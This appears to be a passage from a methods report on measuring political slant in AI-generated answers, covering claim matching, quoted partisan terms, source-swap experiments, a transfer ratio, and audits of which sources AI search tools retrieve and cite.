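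News outlets also differ in what they cite to support a claim. Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav (2025), in *You're Not Gonna Believe This*, studied 476,000 articles from CNN and Fox News. To avoid confusing style with subject, they compared each article's title with those the other outlet published on the same day and analysed the closest matches separately. They checked 100 of the matched pairs by hand, and all covered the same story. CNN cited experts, formal reports and officials more often, while Fox News relied more on other news reports, direct evidence such as photographs, and word-for-word quotation. Two articles can therefore make the same claim in nearly the same words but give readers different reasons to believe it.

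### Changing the presentation but not the facts

In a September 2026 experiment reported in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) listed six to ten facts in each of 60 short news articles, then had a language model write nine altered versions of every article that kept those facts intact. Three versions used more loaded words, three changed which person or group the sentences put in the foreground, and three reordered the information. The model also logged each edit.

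Three other models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, then had to identify whether and how an article was slanted and rewrite it with as little framing as possible. Their rewrites scored about 0.84 out of 1 for preserving the facts, but undid only 4 to 7 percent of the logged edits. Even when a model had correctly identified both the type and direction of the slant, its rewrites undid only 7 percent. Changes of order were the hardest to undo, at 1 to 4 percent.

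The low figures probably overstate the failure, because the models never saw the original articles. They could not know the original order, and a rewrite could be balanced without restoring it. The results for unaltered articles are easier to interpret, and they are a reason for caution about using a model as a judge. Moonshot's Kimi reported a problem in 75 percent of the unaltered articles, compared with 17 percent for DeepSeek's model and 25 percent for Alibaba's Qwen.

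Liu's pairs are also useful for testing measurement tools. A measure of wording should score an original and its loaded version differently, while a comparison of their claims should show no difference.

### Scoring wording on matched claims

To keep wording and claims apart in an AI answer, a researcher can combine these methods:

1. Split the source and the answer into claims with the same tool. Keep the original sentence beside each claim, and record separately who makes the claim.
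2. Replace rival names with a neutral marker, such as "the tax", so that a difference in names does not prevent a match.
3. Match two claims if each would be true whenever the other is.
4. Score the wording of the original sentences, but only for matched claims.
5. For the same claims, note any change in certainty or attribution.
6. List which of the source's claims the answer kept and dropped and which it added. Have raters from both sides mark whom each claim helps, and record the order.

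Recording the speaker separately matters because "a farmer says the tax forced families to sell" and "the tax forced families to sell" are different claims, and the first can be true when the second is false. A strict comparison would treat them as unrelated. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), a fact-checking system, avoids this by storing a core statement of subject, relation and object, and attaching details such as time, place and origin as separate qualifiers. It can then accept the core statement and reject one qualifier. Applied to the farm claim, it would show that an AI answer kept the core statement but dropped the attribution.

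The following passage from an article is invented:

"The House will vote Friday on repealing the death tax. The farmer Ann Reed told a committee that the death tax has forced grieving families to sell their farms. It takes up to 40 percent of an estate. Estates below $15 million owe nothing."

An assistant uses it to write:

"The House will vote Friday on repealing the estate tax. The death tax has forced families to sell their farms. Supporters of the tax say it limits inherited wealth."

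| Claim | Article | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The House will vote on repeal on Friday | "death tax" | "estate tax" | Kept, name replaced |
| The tax has forced families to sell farms | "death tax", attributed to Reed | "death tax", no attribution | Kept, name repeated, attribution dropped |
| The tax takes up to 40 percent | Present | Absent | Dropped |
| Estates below $15 million owe nothing | Present | Absent | Dropped |
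| The tax limits inherited wealth | Absent | Attributed to supporters | Added |

The article uses "death tax" in both matched claims, while the answer uses each of the tax's two names once. The two-phrase index from the earlier worked example scores the article 1.0 and the answer 0.583, so the answer's wording is less Republican than the article's. Two mentions are far too few for a reliable score, and a real study would pool matched claims from many answers. The index also doesn't capture the assistant's omission of the word "grieving", which an AI judge could record by comparing the matched sentences.

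The choice of claims became more balanced as well. In the article, the farm sales and the 40 percent rate support the case for repeal, and the exemption supports the case against it. The answer has one claim for repeal and one against. But the assistant also stated a farmer's testimony as fact, which favours repeal more than the article's own treatment of the farms does. A single slant score would combine these changes and could come out near zero.

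Listing the dropped claims can also expose an omission that no single sentence reveals. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites a conservative German newspaper's report on a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper reported that half of those surveyed found ARD's programmes balanced and that 22 percent thought they leaned left, but it left out the 19 percent who thought they leaned conservative. Both published figures were right, and readers could find the omission only by checking the report against the poll. Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *What's in the News?*, proposed software to compare news articles by what each outlet adds, what it omits and which sources it uses.

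Checking each sentence for accuracy, as *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) does, would not detect such omissions.

### What claim splitting removes

Developers built most claim-splitting tools for fact-checking, where loaded words get in the way. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) present one of the best documented, Claimify, in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. It checks whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and rewrites mixed sentences to keep only the verifiable part. By their standard, a good result from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" is two claims, one about the stars and one about the stripes, without "iconic". The procedure above keeps the original sentences because Claimify's output has already lost much of the slant to be scored.

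Claim extraction skips sentences that make no factual claim. Metropolitansky and Larson tested their extraction method, Claimify, on 396 answers that Microsoft's Copilot had written from web searches. Human annotators found a factual claim in 63 percent of the sentences. The rest, such as advice and general opinion, have no claims to match, so a researcher has to score their wording separately.

Claimify also discards any sentence whose meaning it cannot settle from the context, including sentences that may mix a speaker's view with the writer's. One example is a sentence that says John emphasized how executives had supported him and ends with "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have talked about mentorship, or the writer may have added that interpretation. Such sentences are common in political reporting, and a study of slant should keep them.

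When a tool for extracting claims misses some of those in an answer, the assistant can seem to have selected claims in a slanted way. Claimify's output covered 88 percent of the verifiable details in the Copilot answers, while that of an older tool, VeriScore, covered 56 percent. Almost all the claims from either tool followed from the text, so the tools differed in what they missed. If an assistant restated every claim in an article in new words, and the tool missed details at random, the answer would seem to have dropped about 44 percent of the claims found in the article with VeriScore and about 12 percent with Claimify. A researcher can reduce this error by searching the full text of the answer for each of the article's claims before marking it as dropped.

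The size of a claim is also a choice. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can become two claims, and that one could also extract "California exists". If a tool counts the farm sentence as three claims and the exemption as one, an answer that drops the exemption will appear to keep three quarters of the material. Splitting can also remove context that limits a claim. In another of their examples, a man who defends regulation in a podcast about electric cars becomes someone who "supports government regulations" in general.

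Finally, a list of claims ignores order, just as a frame distribution does, which is why the procedure records it separately.

### Quoted terms

If an assistant writes that opponents call the estate tax the "death tax", it has reported the term without adopting it. The earlier example answer, with two uses of "death tax" and six of "estate tax", scored 0.375. If both uses of "death tax" are quotations and the researcher excludes them, the score falls to 0.167. The correction can be large in news as well, since more than a third of the uses of "death tax" in the newspaper audit mentioned earlier were in quotation marks. The researcher has to exclude quotations from the source too, or the answer will seem to have removed slant that was only in the source's quotations.

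Quotations are excluded from the wording score, but they belong in the count of selected claims, with a note of whose they are. Fan and colleagues found that 49 percent of the informational bias in BASIL was inside quotations, and suggest that outlets choose opinionated quotes to stand in for their own views. An answer that quotes three opponents of the tax and no supporters is one-sided in its selection, even if the assistant's own sentences are plain. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, a 2026 study of how definitions affect bias labels, includes a case of this kind, in which one side gets detailed quotes and the other gets little space or weaker paraphrases.

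Deleting everything in quotation marks to exclude quotations can miss borrowed wording and remove wording that isn't a quotation. "Opponents say the death tax ruins farms" has no quotation marks, so it would stay, though "death tax" may be the opponents' term rather than the assistant's. Writers also use quotation marks to reject a term or to use it ironically. *Punctuation in Quoted Speech* notes that the marks are often the only sign of these scare quotes, because the grammar of the sentence is the same without them.

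*DirectQuote* (Zhang and Liu, 2021), a dataset for training software to find quotations, leaves out the hardest cases. Annotators labeled 10,279 quotations in news articles and matched them to speakers. Zhang and Liu had planned to include mixed quotations, in which only part of a statement is in quotation marks, but dropped them because annotators could not agree where they began and ended. The remaining quotations each contain at least a full clause and come from a speaker whom a reader could identify. An assistant would usually attribute a partisan term with a sentence like "Critics call it the 'death tax'", which fails both tests because the quotation is two words long and the critics are unnamed.

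Current language models can read such sentences better than the software of 2021, but the researcher still has to choose the labels. Three would cover most cases: the assistant uses the term in its own voice, attributes it to someone, or distances itself from it. The model should label each use separately, because an assistant may attribute "death tax" in its first sentence and then use it without attribution. A person should check a sample of the labels, especially those for indirect speech.

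### Terms that assert something disputed

Some loaded terms cannot go on a list of interchangeable names because replacing them changes the claim. One Wikipedia edit that Recasens and colleagues collected changed "Colombian terrorist groups" to "Colombian paramilitary groups". A paramilitary group may or may not use terror, and people who agree on everything such a group has done may still dispute whether it is a terrorist group. Calling something "genocide" is an even more specific claim. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. An assistant endorses this accusation of intent if it uses the word in its own voice, and removes the accusation if it substitutes "killings".

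A researcher can test a term by asking whether someone who accepts the rest of a sentence could call the sentence false because of that term. A supporter of the estate tax may dislike "The House will vote on repealing the death tax" but could not call it false. A government could call a sentence false because it contains "genocide". When a term could make a sentence false in this way, the researcher should treat it as a claim and record who makes it. For "genocide", the researcher would check whether the source and the answer each assert it, attribute it or leave it out.

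The test will not settle every case. "Death tax" suggests that everyone pays, which one reader may take as a claim and another as tone. Two raters can apply the test independently, and the researcher can report results with and without the terms they disagree on.

Emphasis is harder to classify as either wording or selection. The order of an article is part of its presentation, since the same facts can appear in any order, and Liu treats it that way. But a writer with room for only three facts uses the same judgement of importance to choose them and to order them. In a short answer, giving a claim less emphasis often means leaving it out. Reporting order separately from wording and selection avoids having to assign it to either.

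### Does neutral wording exist?

Wikipedia edits give reason to doubt the site's policy assumption that editors can find neutral wording. One edit changed a "pro-life law" to an "anti-abortion law", a term that many of the law's supporters would see as their opponents' choice. "Estate tax" has a similar problem, since it is both the legal name and a phrase that Democrats favoured. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that political neutrality has no clear definition, so neither does political bias, understood as a departure from neutrality.

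This objection is strong against any claim that an answer is neutral, or biased by a certain amount, but weaker against comparisons. *NeuS* (2022), a study of neutral news summaries, found that a difference in positive or negative tone between articles on the same event indicates framing, while the tone of a single article does not, because even a neutral report of a terrorist attack will sound negative. Similarly, Bang and colleagues compared models with one another because they considered it extremely difficult to specify what a model should say on a subject and how it should say it.

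The same approach works for inherited wording. Suppose two articles make identical claims, but one says "death tax" and the other "estate tax", and an assistant's answers based on them score an average of 0.583 and 0.375 over many questions. The gap of 0.208 shows that the assistant's wording followed its sources, whichever score is neutral. If the assistant always wrote "estate tax", the gap would be zero, meaning it had not inherited its wording, but supporters of repeal could still object to the term.

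A comparison also cannot show which of two answers a reader should prefer, and it isolates wording only if the source articles make the same claims. If one article uses "genocide" and the other uses "war", the answers may differ in their claims as well as their wording.

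## How can slant in an answer be traced to the retrieved text?

To find out whether AI answers inherit slant from retrieved documents, researchers have to change the documents' wording or framing and see whether the answers change. A correlation between more conservative sources and more conservative answers would not show that the answers inherited their slant.

### Why resemblance is not enough

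Slant in an answer may come from the question, since a model can pick up a term such as "death tax" from either the user or the retrieved pages. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave ten models pairs of political questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Although the models had no documents to read, their stances differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the direction of the terms. Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. These figures measure stance rather than wording, and some of the paired terms differ in what they claim. But if the models had also been searching the web, a researcher could easily have attributed the difference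 to the retrieved pages.

The topic may also drive both scores. Articles and answers about the border both contain "southern border", one of Rozado's Republican phrases, whatever position they take.

Pooling topics can hide an effect as well as create one. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked their system questions for which a man and a woman were both correct answers, and recorded which one it named when it named only one. It favoured men on some topics and women on others, so the average difference across nine topics was almost exactly zero, although no single topic was balanced. The search step found the woman's article more reliably on eight of the nine topics, yet the system favoured the man on four. Sources and answers can therefore lean in opposite directions, and a weak overall correlation does not prove that the sources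 had no effect.

Finally, the model may tend to use a term regardless of the text it retrieves. A model that always writes "estate tax" will match every article that uses the term. If it also writes the search query, it will search for "estate tax", and this tendency will influence which articles it finds.

### Building the test

The test starts with a neutral question, such as whether the United States should repeal its federal tax on what people leave when they die. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took theirs from national election surveys, whose designers try to avoid partisan terms. The researcher should supply the documents directly instead of letting the model search. This keeps the question and the model's search query the same in every condition, so neither can explain a difference between answers.

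The next step is to get a no-retrieval baseline by having the same model answer the same question without any documents. If the model already writes "estate tax" in the baseline, its use of the term when given an article is weak evidence that the term came from the article.

Refusals can make the no-document baseline misleading. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked models to choose between a liberal and a conservative answer, and scored the choices from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative). Google's Gemma 2 9B refused 89 percent of the questions without documents and 15.5 percent with one document. About 95 percent of the answers it gave without documents were liberal, but its baseline score was −0.10, close to neutral, because refusals count as zero. Researchers should report refusals separately and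 compare only questions that the model answered in every condition.

The main comparison is the source swap, which changes only the slant of the document. The model answers the same question twice, once from a version of an article that uses one side's terms and once from a version that uses the other side's, with the claims matched as the previous section describes. Because the topic, question and model stay the same, they cannot explain a difference between the answers. To test framing instead, the researcher keeps the terms and changes the order or emphasis. Two edited versions of one article isolate slant better than two real articles, which also differ in length, style and outlet, but editing can make the text sound unnatural.

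The model should answer each version several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers, and with only one answer per version, a difference between versions could be due to chance. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran each of their slanted prompts five times. On multiple-choice questions, most models rarely contradicted themselves, but Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 17 percent of cases on one set. Written answers varied more than multiple-choice ones.

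If the model reads several documents, their order should be randomized. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma relied most on the first documents for political questions, while Qwen 2.5 7B relied more evenly on documents in all positions. If the conservative article always came first, the effect of its position could look like a preference for conservative wording.

The last condition is a placebo document, a text on the same topic and of similar length without either side's terms or arguments. For the estate tax, it could be a guide to filing the return. Any document may make an answer longer, more formal or less likely to be a refusal, and comparing the placebo with the baseline shows these effects. Comparing each slanted version with the placebo also shows whether one side's wording has more influence. A difference is plausible because, in the study by Macmillan-Scott and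 colleagues, prompts favouring one side moved answers 0.74 points from the neutral baseline and prompts favouring the other moved them only 0.23.

The table gives invented average scores for four models, with higher scores for more Republican wording.

| No document | Placebo | Liberal version | Conservative version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | House vocabulary, nothing inherited |
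| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Any document changes the wording |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.52 | The model inherits only conservative wording |
| 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.52 | The model inherits wording from both sides |

### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio expresses how much of the difference between two sources reaches the answers:

transfer ratio = (answer slant from source A − answer slant from source B) / (slant of source A − slant of source B)

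Suppose the conservative version of an article scores 0.70 and the liberal version 0.30, and the answers based on them score 0.52 and 0.40, respectively, as in the last row of the table. The answers differ by 0.12 and the sources by 0.40, a ratio of 0.30, so 30 percent of the difference between the sources remains in the answers.

A ratio of 0 means the answers did not follow the sources' wording, though they may still be slanted. A ratio of 1 means the full difference between the sources appears in the answers, even if the answers don't match their sources. Answers of 0.60 and 0.20 from the same two articles would also give a ratio of 1, though each answer would be 0.10 further towards the Democrats than its source.

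A ratio above 1 means that the model amplifies the difference. This could happen if an article uses both names for the tax and the model keeps only the more common one. A negative ratio means that the answers shift in the opposite direction from their sources, perhaps because the model adds the other side's terms for balance. Noise can also push a ratio above 1 or below 0.

The ratio is plain arithmetic. Its closest published equivalent is the "sensitivity" that Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, estimated. They trained 60 versions of an embedder, the part of a search system that turns texts into vectors, and picked 20 that ranged evenly from favouring liberal documents to favouring conservative ones. They then connected each of the 20 to six language models, which again chose between a liberal and a conservative answer. Their formula is:

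R = s·E + L + ε

Here E is the average leaning of the retrieved documents, R is that of the answers, L is the model's leaning without documents, ε is noise and s is the sensitivity. Subtracting the formula for one source from the formula for another removes L, and s is then the transfer ratio, apart from noise. The results for all six models fell roughly along straight lines, with different slopes.

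A model with a strong leaning can still be sensitive to its documents. Mistral 7B scored −0.81 without documents, yet it was more sensitive to them than the Gemma models, which started much closer to the centre. A study therefore has to measure leaning (L) and sensitivity (s) separately. The sensitivities describe how models choose between two prepared answers, not how they word an answer. Changing the embedder also changes both the claims a model reads and the language they are written in.

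The ratio should come from the swap, because comparing answers with and without documents can mislead. In the same study, Llama 3.1 405B scored −0.81 without documents and −0.47 with documents that averaged −0.43. Without the noise term, the formula cannot explain how liberal documents made the model less liberal. Kim and colleagues attribute such gaps to factors like the documents' quality and relevance. The prompt may also have contributed, since it included the instruction to answer from the context only when there was a document. Or the model may mix its own leaning with that of the documents, which would put the result between the two.

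The invented scores fit such a mixture. If the model's own vocabulary scores 0.44, and the weights are 70 percent for that vocabulary and 30 percent for the source, the answers will score about 0.52 and 0.40.

With several documents, each position has its own ratio. Zhao and colleagues extended the formula this way, and for political questions it predicted the results of untested arrangements with an R² between 0.90 and 0.99. Suppose the ratios for five positions are 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Swapping all five documents gives a total of 0.30, while swapping only the last gives 0.02, which a researcher could mistake for almost no inheritance. Some positions had negative weights in the study's gender tests with five documents. The formula also underestimated Qwen's most extreme results, so a ratio from two strongly slanted sources may not hold for milder ones.

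### Measurement error and intervals

The subtractions in the ratio cancel any constant error in the scores. Other errors can change the ratio in either direction.

Choosing articles by their scores on a noisy index can exaggerate the gap between them. If a researcher picks two articles because the index scored them 0.70 and 0.30, some of that 0.40 gap is probably luck. If the true gap is 0.30 and the answers differ by 0.12, the ratio of the answer gap to the article gap is 0.40, not the 0.30 calculated from the index scores. The researcher can avoid this error by choosing the articles with one instrument and measuring them with another.

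Noise distorts the result more when a researcher fits a line through many sources and answers. Random error in the source scores reduces the line's slope by the share of the scores' variation that is noise. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that share at 63 percent for newspapers, which would make a true ratio of 0.30 appear as about 0.11.

An instrument may also work better on articles than on short answers. If it detects 80 percent of the true difference between articles but only 50 percent of the difference between answers, a true answer-to-article ratio of 0.48 will come out as 0.30. If it instead misses more of the slant in the articles than in the answers, the ratio will come out too large. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate documents. In a small test, it agreed with human raters on 60 percent of labels (left, centre or right), while the humans agreed with one another on 64 percent.

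Random errors in the answers' scores do not bias the ratio, but they widen the interval around it. Suppose that scores for repeated answers to a question have a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the effect of the swap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.20. With the source gap fixed at 0.40 and an estimated ratio of 0.30, the 95 percent intervals would be:

| Questions | Answers per version | Total answers | 95 percent interval |
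|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.18 to 0.42 |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.21 to 0.39 |

For the same number of answers, more questions give a narrower interval than more repeats. Repeats are still necessary for studying a particular question.

If the source gap varies between questions, the researcher can use a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for the ratio. A program draws a new sample of questions from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. It should draw each question with all its answers, because answers to the same question are not independent. It should also average the gaps before dividing, since a single question with two nearly identical sources could otherwise produce a very large ratio.

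Average gaps are also more reliable than counts of reversed stances. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues scored written answers with each of three AI judges separately. The average effects differed from the combined result by only 0.09 points, but the share of term changes that reversed a model's stance ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent, depending on the judge.

### A precedent from cable news

*Media Slant is Contagious* similarly examines whether Fox News, a conservative cable channel, made the language of local newspapers more Republican. A correlation between Fox viewing and Republican phrases would be weak evidence, because newspapers in conservative areas might use those phrases even if nobody there watched Fox.

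The researchers fitted the penalized estimator to speeches in Congress from 2005 to 2008, which gave each of 14,224 two-word phrases a partisan weight. They then scored roughly the first 80 words of each of 15.1 million articles from 718 newspapers and classed an article as Republican if its weighted score was above zero. They measured a newspaper's slant as the share of its articles classed as Republican. The same rule classed 71 percent of Republican speeches and 42 percent of Democratic speeches as Republican, so it is unreliable for classifying any single text.

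The researchers could not assign people to watch Fox, so they used its channel number as an instrument, something that affects viewing but is otherwise unconnected to newspapers' language. People watch low-numbered channels more, and cable companies had set the numbers largely for arbitrary historical reasons. Where Fox's number was 11 places lower, viewing was about 0.19 standard deviations higher and newspapers' language was about 0.1 standard deviations more Republican. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that one standard deviation more viewing made newspapers' language about half a standard deviation more Republican. This equals roughly 3.5 more Republican articles in every hundred, or a quarter of the gap between Fox and its liberal rival MSNBC.

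This reading holds only if channel numbers are unrelated to local politics and affect newspapers only through viewing. As a placebo test, the researchers looked at newspapers from 1995 and 1996, before Fox News had begun to affect them, and found no link between slant and the channel's later position. The test is weak because it covers only 139 newspapers and its margin of error is wide.

In a source swap, the instrument is a random draw that determines which version the model reads. The draw cannot depend on anything about the question, whereas a channel number could depend on local politics. Dividing the average gap between answers by the average gap between sources also reduces the effect of random errors in individual source scores, as long as those scores were not used to decide which version counted as conservative. In the newspaper study, the estimates based on channel numbers were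 larger than those from ordinary regression, and the researchers consider measurement error a likely reason.

The newspapers in the study were probably responding to readers whose views had changed. Slant also rose in stories about local subjects, which Fox did not cover, and the increase followed the channel's growing influence on voters. The study is therefore not evidence that newspapers copied Fox's wording. In a source swap, by contrast, only the document changes, so a reliable difference between the answers has to come from the document's text.

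### House vocabulary as a rival cause

A model's own habitual vocabulary cannot create a difference between its answers when the retrieved source is swapped, because the same model writes both. But it can keep the difference small, and it can make an answer resemble a source that did not influence it.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied how much of a text's wording models replace when asked to revise it. They used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and then revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and feedback and measured the change in word frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Rozado used for partisan phrases.

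The students' revisions mostly diverged from their drafts by 0.2 to 0.3. When asked for a general revision, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini reached nearly three times the students' level. The models used 40 to 60 percent fewer pronouns and 57 to 90 percent more adjectives. In a separate comparison of the essays' meaning, the students' revisions moved in many directions, while the models' moved in a common one, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits.

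The models replaced much of each essay's vocabulary even though the essay was in their input, so a model could well read "death tax" throughout an article and use a different term. But the models were asked for a general revision, which encourages rewriting, and the essays were not about a partisan issue. The study also counted all words, so it does not show whether the models' preferred words favour a party. Scoring answers written without retrieval for partisan phrases would test that.

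Revisions can also change claims. One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A researcher who matches the claims in the sources therefore also has to check the claims in the answers.

Any revision changes some words, so the students' own revisions serve as a baseline. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used variation within human texts as the baseline. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of a text and asked for a continuation in the same style. They compared the continuation with what the human author wrote next, on dimensions such as how narrative or how informational the text was.

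Human authors also change style partway through a text. In the English collection, the second parts were on average noticeably more informational than the first. To allow for this, Milička and colleagues divided each model's average shift by the standard error of the differences between the two human parts:

benchmark score = average of (human second part − model's continuation) / standard error of (human second part − human first part)

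A given shift therefore gets a lower score on a dimension where human texts vary a lot. But a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so a score of 20 does not mean that a model's shift is 20 times the usual difference between two parts of a text. Dividing by the standard deviation, which does not shrink this way, is better for comparing studies of different sizes.

Most models shifted in the same directions in English, for example towards more explicit references. Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, had no systematic effect, so lowering it is unlikely to remove house vocabulary. But GPT-3.5's style changed considerably when ChatGPT's long system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) replaced a short one. The system prompt should therefore stay the same in every condition of a source swap.

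Inherited slant can also be compared with the usual variation between answers. In the earlier example, repeated answers to a question had a standard deviation of 0.25, so the gap of 0.12 is about half a standard deviation. The earlier label-shuffling check applies here too. If randomly sorted groups of answers often differ by as much as 0.12, the swap does not show that the model inherited any slant.

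## What slant do retrieval and source choice bring in?

In a source swap the researcher chooses the documents, but in ordinary use the assistant finds them itself. Its queries, search results and choice of pages can each favour one side before it writes its answer. Researchers have audited the searches and citations of several assistants, but these audits do not compare the wording of answers with the wording of their sources, so they cannot show whether an assistant adopted any slant from its sources.

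### From the query to the citation

In *Inside AI’s election news diet*, a study for the newsletter Free Systems, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) recorded what five AI models searched for, found and cited when asked about the American midterm elections. They asked the models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the vote. They collected more than 15,750 answers, about five per model for each race and day.

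The models already differed in their queries. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6 percent. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and mostly looked up positions, while Grok looked up the candidates, the issues and how to vote. Such differences can affect framing even when the queries contain no partisan phrases. In the terms of the Policy Frames Codebook, an answer written from polls will probably be mostly about public sentiment and political factors, whereas one written from the candidates' positions has more room for economics or morality.

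About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also relied on Wikipedia and polls. These shares do not show which model had the more slanted input, because an answer that uses both candidates' sites equally may be more balanced than one based on a single news report, even though campaign sites are openly one-sided.

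Most pairs of models shared less than 10 percent of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. GPT's most-used news outlet was the Associated Press, Claude's was Yahoo, Gemini's was PBS and Grok's was the *New York Times*. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, more often than any site that averages polls. Two assistants with the same transfer ratio could therefore give differently slanted answers simply because they retrieved different pages.

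### Do the results lean to one side?

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied questions that real users, not researchers, asked on a website where people compare answers from two AI search models and pick the better one. Between March and May 2025, 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity produced 366,087 citations on the site, 9 percent of them to news outlets. Yang rated each outlet from −1 to 1 by whether Democrats or Republicans shared its links more, using a dataset based on over 1.5 million Twitter accounts matched to voter registration records. The cited news leaned liberal for all three companies, and the models rarely cited outlets with low credibility.

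Models from the same company cited much more similar news outlets than models from different companies did. On a scale where 1 means two models divide their news citations among outlets in the same proportions, pairs from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. This suggests that much of the choice of outlets depends on a company's search system rather than the particular language model.

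Yang also examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user preferred one. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets was significantly associated with the user's choice, so a developer who relied on such ratings would not be alerted if an assistant's sources were one-sided.

A search system's citations can lean liberal even if the system does not favour liberal sources. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* that many widely trusted American outlets have left-leaning ratings, so a system that selected only for trust would also cite more of them. The lean also appears outside AI search. Yang cites an earlier comparison, covering more than 80,000 queries in 11 countries, in which an AI search tool was slightly less left-leaning than Google News.

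Damião and colleagues counted the parties, politicians and issues that appeared in the results instead of rating outlets. Before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, they had bots send neutral queries, such as "European elections 2024", to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five European countries and 15 American counties. They collected about 4,360 first pages of results, along with 205 answers from Copilot and ChatGPT.

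In Europe, the search engines mentioned the far right more often than polls, past election results or news coverage would predict. In the United States, 83 percent of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters than to Democratic ones. The figure fell to 62 percent without the economy, an issue that most voters care about. The other three search engines were more balanced. These counts measure which subjects appear but not how the pages treat them, and many articles that mention a far-right party criticize it.

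The issues in Copilot's answers closely resembled those in the results from Bing, which Microsoft also owns. Copilot had live access to the web, so its answers may have followed its search results. But the two chatbots gave only 77 answers about the American election between them, and nobody tested whether changing the search results would change the answers.

A query's wording can shift search results away from the political side it resembles. In *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, Poudel and Weninger (2025) searched Google News, Bing News and DuckDuckGo News for 57 debate topics, each alone and then with "Biden" or "Trump" added, and collected the results within ten hours in autumn 2024. Google returned the most politically neutral sources, while Bing and DuckDuckGo were more likely to return right-leaning ones. On all three, adding "Trump", which they treat as a right-leaning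 query, shifted the results towards left-leaning sources.

Poudel and Weninger note that the names make these queries about a politician and do not indicate the searcher's own politics. The result is less strange than it sounds because left-leaning outlets write a great deal about Trump, much of it critical. Trump was also running for president that autumn and Biden no longer was, so the two names probably brought up different kinds of news. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when a model searches for "death tax repeal" instead of "estate tax repeal". Testing that would require pairs of queries that differ only in a partisan phrase.

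### When the ranking model favours one side

An embedder ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the question's vector, which depends on wording and emphasis as well as subject. A neutral question about the effects of a higher minimum wage might be closer to articles about workers' living standards than to articles about small businesses cutting jobs. If so, the system would tend to retrieve the liberal argument even though both kinds of article are relevant.

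In the experiment described earlier, Kim and colleagues used GTE-base, a small open embedding model. They gave it political questions and a collection of social media posts, news articles and congressional newsletters. The documents it ranked first leaned liberal, averaging −0.43. Some of that lean may come from the collection, since an embedder can retrieve only what is there, and Kim and colleagues say this measure can't separate the collection's influence from the embedder's.

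They then retrained the embedder on pairs of documents to move conservative texts closer to the questions and liberal texts further away. To preserve its general ability, they changed only its last few layers in some versions and averaged the retrained model with the original in others. Light retraining reversed the lean with very little loss of accuracy on a separate test of questions about Wikipedia articles, but heavier retraining reduced accuracy.

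A neutral embedder did not usually produce neutral answers. Most of the language models leaned liberal on their own, so the retrieved documents had to lean conservative to offset them. The reason follows from the formula in the previous section. Without the noise term, the answers balance when

E = −L / s

where E is the documents' leaning, L the model's own and s its sensitivity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's leaning is −0.30 and its sensitivity is 0.50. The documents would then need an average leaning of 0.60. If the sensitivity were only 0.20, they would need 1.50, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1, so no choice of documents could balance that model's answers.

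An assistant that retrieves mostly conservative pages to offset a liberal model will also cite mostly conservative pages, so readers who follow the links will find mostly one side of the argument.

Zhao and colleagues kept the same embedder and changed the order of the documents after retrieval. They divided the collection into liberal and conservative documents, searched each part separately, and used a program called a reranker to fill each position in the list from one side or the other with a chosen probability. This let them estimate how much each position influenced four open models, as the previous section describes. In tests on politics and gender, these estimates predicted the answers' leaning in 17 of 24 settings.

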